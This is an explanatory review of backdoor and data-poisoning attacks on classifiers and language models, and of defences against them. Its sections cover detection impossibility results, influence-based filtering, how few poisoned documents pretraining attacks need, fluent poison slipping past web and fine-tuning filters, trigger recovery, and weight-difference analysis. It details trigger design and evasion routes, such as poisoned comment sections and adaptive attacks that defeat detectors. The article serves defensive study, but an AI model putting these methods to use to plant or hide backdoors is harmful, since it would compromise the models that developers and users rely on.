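Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 clean film reviews, half of them positive. An attacker adds 100 negative reviews labeled "positive", all containing the same trigger. The trigger might be a nonsense word, as in "The plot drags qz and the ending falls flat." Or it might be an ordinary subject, such as trains: "The plot, set mostly on a train, drags and the ending falls flat." Forty of the clean reviews, 20 positive and 20 negative, also mention trains.

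Word counts make the nonsense word easy to spot, because it appears in 100 reviews and all of them are labeled positive. Trains come up in 140 reviews, and 120 of those (86%) are labeled positive. Words like "superb" also have a high positive share, because they express praise. Someone reading a list of such words might wonder why "train" was on it, but the count alone doesn't make it more suspicious than "superb".

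Perplexity separates the two triggers even more clearly. Suppose an eight-word review has a perplexity of 50 without a trigger. Inserting "qz" with a probability of 1/131,072 raises the perplexity to 120 if the other probabilities stay the same, so ONION gives "qz" a score of 70. Adding "set mostly on a train" leaves the perplexity at 50 if its words are on average as predictable as the rest. Deleting only "train" would leave a broken phrase, so ONION would probably keep the word.

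The two triggers look much more alike inside the classifier. If "drags" and "falls flat" together lower the score by 4, the trigger has to raise it by more than 4, whether it is a nonsense word or a mention of a train. The network therefore has to represent either trigger strongly, and the poisoned reviews may form a group. That group would contain only poison if the trigger were "qz", but with trains it could also contain the 40 clean reviews, and discarding it would leave the classifier with almost no reviews about trains. A group also isn't proof of poison, since reviews of musicals might form one too. The labels are better evidence, because 100 of the 120 negative reviews that mention trains are mislabeled.

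The 20 clean negative reviews about trains also work against the backdoor, but the poison outnumbers them five to one. A subject can be too common in the clean data to work as a trigger. If 2,000 clean reviews mentioned trains, half of them negative, only 9% of the negative reviews about trains would have the wrong label, and the classifier would fit the training data better by ignoring the poison.

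### Planted and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT turn this difficulty into a general argument. Classical statistical methods can find planted points in a dataset because they assume something about the clean ones, for instance that they roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images or text. Without one, they argue, a trigger can't be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data.

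To illustrate this, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat". Some triggers work without poisoned training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

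*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural triggers in models trained on clean data, including a downloaded text model. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that objects already present in photo collections can serve as effective triggers with only a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

Two datasets could contain identical image files of cats in hats, even though an attacker put the hats on the cats in one and the cats' owners did in the other. A filter that examines only the files has to treat both datasets the same way, so it either keeps the attacker's images or deletes innocent ones.

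The argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only when the two datasets are identical. Khaddaj and colleagues describe their hat images as at least somewhat realistic, and suggest that more careful editing could make them look unmodified even to a person. But those images had correct labels, whereas many attacks on text use false ones. In natural data, 100 negative reviews that all mention trains and are all labeled "positive" would be a strange coincidence. A defender can use this by assuming that labels normally match the content. This is consistent with the argument, which rules out only filters that make no assumptions about the data.

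The defender's goal also matters. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, calls weaknesses in clean models "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. It hypothesizes that these vulnerabilities cause false alarms in backdoor detectors. Such an alarm is a mistake if the defender is trying to catch an attacker, but it may be useful if the defender wants a reliable model, since anyone can exploit a natural vulnerability like the tennis ball.

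Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. Their detector knows the exact distribution of clean data and has to decide whether a training set of $N$ examples contains poison. All it knows about the poison is that its distribution is at least $1-\beta$ away from the clean one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large, keeping the probability of error down to $\alpha$ in every case requires at least about

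$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. To see where the square root comes from, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, while poison comes from a secret thousandth of them ($\beta = 0.001$). No single example looks suspicious. The first clue comes when examples start to repeat, which takes roughly as many draws as the square root of the size of the secret part. For black-and-white MNIST images, an error probability of 10% would require more than $10^{116}$ examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about 10.

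The theorem describes the worst case over all possible kinds of data and poison. It doesn't require the poison to teach the model anything, whereas a backdoor needs a pattern that the model can learn. In a separate toy example, though, Pichler and colleagues construct an attack that changes a classifier and passes a given detector. They accept that detection can work in specific settings, and conclude that detectors need assumptions about the data or the attack.

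Detecting triggers at test time has a similar limit. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender must then decide whether a given input is the trigger. If the attacker can choose the trigger freely, they can pick a pair of functions either of which could be the original, so the defender can't tell which one was altered. Defense becomes possible if the trigger is picked at random after the attacker has fixed the original function, and if the function class is simple enough for the number of changed inputs. A subject that an attacker chose on purpose doesn't meet the first condition.

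### Looking for the strongest feature

Since every filter needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one that is tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let $g(k)$ be the average margin by which a model prefers the given labels of examples with the feature, when $k$ other such examples are in its training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

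$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

For a working backdoor, $g$ is small without poison and large with it, so $g$ has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other. For each attack they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of it. This gives a table $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the effect of training example $j$ on the output for example $i$. If a group $G$ of $p$ examples out of $n$ shares a feature, the feature's strength is approximately

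$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G}W_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}W_{ij}\Big).$$

A group scores highly when its members help each other much more than the rest of the dataset helps them. Groups of poisoned images should score highly, because the network can learn the trigger only from those images. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts from random groups and swaps members to improve them. The defender then discards the images that appear most often in the resulting groups.

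In tests on eight attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones, the defense discarded 10% of the training set (20% in one case). Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by about two or three points. Spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or lower against three of the eight attacks. But Inverse Self-Paced Learning did better than the defense against six of the eight and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. That method assumes that training on poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples.

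The strongest-feature assumption failed at first for one attack. Adding more poison to the half-sized training sets had no effect on the output, probably because the backdoor was already at full strength. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to diagnose it.

A clean dataset also has a strongest feature. It could be a rare dog breed, for example, since each new photograph greatly improves accuracy on that breed. A defender who always discards 10% of the data could lose such photographs. All eight test datasets contained poison, so the experiments did not measure this loss on clean data. In principle, the method could work on fluent triggers, because training on some mislabeled reviews about trains would make the model more likely to give the others the same wrong label. But clean reviews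 about trains would weaken this effect, and the experiments covered only images.

### Hidden in the text or hidden in the model

Even if neither a reader nor a language model detects anything odd in a trigger's text, its effect on the poisoned model may still be detectable.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how much ten attacks on image classifiers change the images and how far apart poisoned and clean images are in the network's features. One attack, which slightly reduces the number of colors, changes CIFAR-10 images less than a fifth as much as BadNets does on average. But at a 5% poison rate, its poisoned images were almost as far from clean ones in the network's features, with a silhouette score of 0.50 compared with 0.51 for BadNets.

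Conversely, one of the adaptive attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to hide in a network's representations had a silhouette score of only 0.05 at a 0.3% poison rate and still succeeded 92% of the time. However, its trigger at test time changed the image more than twice as much as the BadNets trigger did. Every type of attack left more than a small trace in at least one of three places: the images, the features or the network's weights. Tajalli and colleagues also warn that some attacks leave little trace in the features because they failed to implant a backdoor.

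For language models, some of the best evidence comes from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method inspects inputs to a trained model and does not filter training data. It asks whether examples that the defender trusts can explain the model's response to a new input. The defender changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records how the loss on each example goes up and down. Inputs that the model processes in the same way should have losses that move together. The score for an input $x$ is its average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

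$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the changing weights and $\hat y$ for the original model's response. A low score suggests that the model is doing something it doesn't do on trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to give a fixed hostile reply when it encountered a trigger. In one version the trigger was a fixed tag. In the other, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was a biography that described a software engineer. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing:

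| Detector | Fixed tag | Software engineer's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder (VAE) | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Functional attribution | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first two detectors measure how far an input's representation lies from clean ones, and they performed close to chance on the biographies. The autoencoder, which checks how well it can reconstruct a representation, did no better. But TED, which also uses the model's internal representations, detected a moderate signal from the semantic trigger that the distance measures missed.

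As with GradSentry, the near-perfect result for functional attribution may be partly due to the output, because the method measures the loss on the model's own response and every triggered response was the same hostile sentence. The method also takes about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the others, and needs trusted examples that don't activate the backdoor.

Some poison has no trigger in the wording. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that learn to insert biased content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The poison is 10 to 50 examples added to 1,000 clean ones. The method audits the fine-tuned model by comparing it with the base model. It picks the three tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for a phrase that occurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses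 to one of those tasks and never in the base model's.

The second step is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions. Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models and reported that detection was more reliable for stronger attacks and that clean models caused few false alarms. The auditor's list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. If the model expresses a bias in different words each time, there may be no phrase common enough to find.

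## Filtering the training data of large language models

Most of the filters described so far compare an example with others that have the same label. Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web, uses no labels, so a filter cannot compute the center or main directions of each class. The poison can also be much scarcer. Tran and colleagues poisoned at least 0.5% of their image dataset. A few hundred poisoned documents would make up one or two millionths of a large pretraining set. At that rate, Tran and colleagues' lemma would guarantee separation only if poisoned and clean representations were about 1,900 standard deviations apart.

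Spectral signatures, activation clustering and CUBE also need a network that has already trained on the poison, and few developers would pay for a large pretraining run only to throw the model away. A smaller model could be used instead, though none of the studies below tried this. A model with 600 million parameters needs about a twentieth of the computing that one with 13 billion needs for the same text. GradSentry scores each example separately and so doesn't need classes, but its tests used fine-tuning sets of at most 5,000 examples.

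### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison a pretraining set must contain for an attack to work. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular string. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

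The trigger in this experiment was an odd string that ordinary documents don't contain, and the gibberish after it would have a very high perplexity. The result shows how little poison an attack needs, but not that such poison would get past a filter. A smaller experiment used more natural-looking poison, ordinary text that switched from English to German after a made-up Latin phrase. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

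The same was true of fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. So the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behavior and the model, but adding clean data does not protect against the attack.

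Fluent poison may follow the same rule. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on web text mixed with short passages that favor one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They report shares of the training tokens, but these convert easily into amounts, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how much more often the model preferred the favored company than a model without poison did:

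| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the larger model was trained on eleven times as much clean text. The other three model sizes roughly fit this pattern.

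These figures are for models straight after pretraining. Developers then train models further to follow instructions, which removed most of the effect. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the change in preference fell from as much as 19 points to at most 3. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training.

A stronger attack did survive in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic study mentioned in the first section. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command in 20% of tests in one run. The rate was 0.8% with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, or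 2,500 documents. A test counted as a success if the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed therefore had only a slight effect after the full training.

An ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name, worked much better than the rare string. At a poison rate of 0.1%, its success rate was 93%, compared with an average of 10.5% for the rare string. But Hu and colleagues tested lower poison rates only with the rare string, so it isn't clear how few documents the ordinary trigger would need.

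### What a 1% false positive rate means

Suppose a defender filters the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents are equally long, the dataset has about 155 million of them. A filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would remove 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and 1.55 million clean ones. The table shows how this changes with the false positive rate:

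| False positive rate | Clean documents discarded | Discarded per poisoned document caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,550,000 | 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 155,000 | 690 |
| 0.0001% | 155 | 0.7 |

Losing 1% of the data would hardly hurt the model, since developers already discard most of what they collect from the web. The false alarms matter more if someone wants to know whether an attack took place. Reading everything the first filter flagged would take one person about 13 years at one minute per document. The discarded documents may also all concern one subject or come from one group of writers, in which case losing 1% of the data could remove much of what the model would have learned about that subject or group.

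Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to find nearly all the poison because a small amount is enough for an attack to work. Whether they do depends on how much the attacker can add. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so a filter that removed 60% of 250 would probably have stopped the attack. If the attacker had added 2,500, the filter would have had to remove 96% to leave the same 100.

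Hu and colleagues also base their argument on how natural their documents look rather than on tests with filters. Every poisoned document contained the same command with the same web address, so at a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, a search for unusual recurring strings could well have found them. Such a search would be less reliable with 2,500 documents, because many harmless addresses appear that often.

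### What ordinary web filters let through

Developers filter pretraining text, mainly to remove junk. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues copied web pages with comment sections, replaced the real comments with poisoned text, and ran the pages through the public filters behind Dolma 3, a large open training set. These filters check length, repetition, language and a quality score. They passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

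The filters were strict in other respects but did little to catch poison, because they score whole documents and a comment of about 40 words barely changes the score of a long page. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with poisoned reviews and three other public pipelines.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed unnatural poison, such as gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the fluent false claims kept their meaning. A good rewriter preserves a document's meaning, so rewriting can't be expected to remove poison that lies in that meaning.

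### A fine-tuning set that filters could not clean

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to filter much more carefully. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defenses on sets based on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. The poisoned sets make a model favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, although their answers look like ordinary short replies and don't mention the target openly. The researchers measured the attack's success as the share of 50 variants of "Name your favourite…" that the fine-tuned model answered with the target. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never gave that answer.

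Some defenses assumed a defender who suspects poisoning but knows nothing specific about it. Others had full knowledge of the method and the target. The word-frequency filter flags examples whose words are unusually common compared with a reference dataset, and the judge is a language model that reads the examples. An ordinary backdoor with an inserted nonsense word served as a check that the filters worked:

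| Filter | Poison flagged, ordinary backdoor | Clean examples flagged | Poison flagged, *Phantom Transfer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, no knowledge | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency, full knowledge | – | – | 4.3–5.4% |
| Judge, no knowledge | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Judge, full knowledge | – | – | 1.4–5.8% |

Both filters without special knowledge caught all the poison from the ordinary backdoor. The judge with full knowledge also found all the poison in four subtler datasets from earlier research and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean examples. Against the new attack, the word-frequency filters did about as well as chance, and the judge without knowledge of the attack flagged clean data more often than poisoned data.

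The next table gives the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, after each defense. Isolation forest is a general outlier detector that looks for points which a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The trained classifier learned from examples of the actual poison:

| Defense | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
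| Word frequency, no knowledge | 36% | 59% | 84% | 72% |
| Word frequency, full knowledge | 34% | 57% | 84% | 68% |
| Judge, no knowledge | 34% | 47% | 62% | 74% |
| Judge, full knowledge | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
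| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Trained classifier | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |

With only 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. But paraphrasing clearly helped, cutting the success rate by half or more for three of the four targets. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them. Even after paraphrasing, the poisoned models named the target far more often than clean ones did.

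The four filters based on representations were unlikely to work in this test, because they need a clean majority and the datasets were 100% poisoned. The representations also came from a general-purpose text encoder, not from a model trained on the poison, so training couldn't have amplified the signal. A defender who has to filter before training would also lack such a model. The failures of the judge and the classifier are stronger evidence, since neither needs a clean majority. The classifier had to sort examples into five classes, clean data and the four kinds of poison, and it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

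The attack also requires poisoning a large share of the training data. In a separate test on Google's Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. An attacker who can add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little this way. A developer who fine-tunes on a whole dataset from one untrusted supplier is at greater risk.

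Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The trigger was semantic, and models favored Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan and, to a lesser degree, when it mentioned the United States. Neither paraphrasing nor the judge with full knowledge removed the backdoor.

Filters also did badly in a test with much less poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples tied to a topic with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. It tested a language model judge and three anomaly detectors for text, each set to flag 2% of the examples. Most configurations found no poison, while flagging 2% at random would have caught about two poisoned examples.

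### Records of where data came from

Hu and colleagues, Graf and colleagues, and Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and who could have changed it. Making a trigger fluent does not help an attacker evade a rule based on origin, because the rule does not depend on how the text reads.

Graf and colleagues make the most specific proposals for web data. A developer could strip comments from pages or filter them separately from the main text. It could also give less weight in training to pages where anyone can post without an account. Comparing copies of a page from different dates would show what visitors had added in between.

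None of the three papers measures how much poison such rules would stop or how much good text they would remove. Trusted sources are not always safe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Provenance records would be most useful after an incident, since a developer who traced one poisoned document to its source could remove everything else from that source. Baracaldo and colleagues' filter needs the same kind of records.

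### Testing the finished model

Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker must choose the poison before training, while the defender can study both the data and the finished model afterwards. If checking the model reveals the trigger, the defender can also search the training data for it.

The simplest check is to question the model directly. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions like "What's your favourite thing?" and used another model to judge the answers. This check flagged every test of the standard pro-Reagan attack, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions were much less effective on the backdoored versions because the questions rarely contain the trigger.

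In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. They backdoored about 800 models made from six base language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

The most successful method, which was also the crudest, inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This was an easy version of the task, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger.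 They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that overcome a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also confuse the ranking. In one model, 97% of random tokens made it label a harmful prompt as safe, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly small changes to the input affect the way the model's weights control a behavior such as refusal. If $\sigma_1(x)$ is this sensitivity for an input $x$, each candidate $c$ gets the score

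$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ contains the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ does not. A planted trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, so the sensitivity drops. Keeping only candidates with a score of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results.

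Semantic triggers were harder to identify exactly. One set of backdoors used various phrases for Joe Biden as triggers, but in one model phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behavior, up to 97% of the time. A defender searching for the trigger can therefore learn that it involves American politicians without learning which one the attacker chose. However, a broad trigger is also easier to find by accident, which helps the defender.

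Another attack made models speak badly of a particular person whenever that person came up. The strongest version succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The training prompts contained no inserted word, and Hughes and colleagues say a token search can't find this backdoor unless the defender suspects who the target is. They also found that some backdoors moved scores on a truthfulness benchmark by up to 10 points, and they suggest that defenders watch for such changes. But they measured the changes against a clean copy of the model, which their defender doesn't have.

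A defender who has clean copies can look for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the difference $\Delta W$ between the weights of the suspect model and those of a trusted one. Let $x_l[k]$ be the input to layer $l$ of the original model for token $k$. The length of $\Delta W_l\, x_l[k]$ measures how much the fine-tuning changed that layer's response to the token. Averaging this length over the layer's input matrices gives a score $\sigma_l(k)$ for every token in the vocabulary.

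These raw scores say more about the original model than about the fine-tuning. Even two unrelated clean models largely agree on which tokens score highly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method scores each token by its highest $z$ in the early layers and reports the top-scoring token. In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result, that token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the trigger phrase. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method wasn't just detecting unusual opening phrases.

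Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. The first kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and filled those layers with harmless changes. The second trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the backdoor still worked every time. Both attacks require control of the training itself, so an attacker who can only supply data could not use either.

The method's other limits matter more for poisoned data. It needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, so it can't find a backdoor introduced during pretraining. The tested models had at most 500 million parameters, and one example in eight contained the trigger. Khilar tested only triggers that were short fixed phrases. A trigger such as a writing style or a broad subject has no single token for the method to report.

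### Official guidance

The main US reference on these attacks is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD, the report describes ways to reduce the risk from each type of attack and assesses the limits of those methods. Filtering is one of several methods it recommends. *AI Under Fire*, the security company Venafi's summary of an earlier edition, lists sanitizing the data before training, clustering it, and keeping verifiable records of its origin as protection against attacks that lower accuracy.

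Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, put less faith in filtering. They argue that nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, so it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The agent still has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger looks like. This defense works when a monitor can recognize the command as harmful, but not when the model only describes a company slightly too favorably.

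In a presentation about the NIST report, Vassilev says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can make a model fail. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up less than a sixth of that share of the training data. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant, the poisoned share will keep falling as training sets grow, and a filter tested at a fixed percentage of poison will have an easier task in the test than in use.
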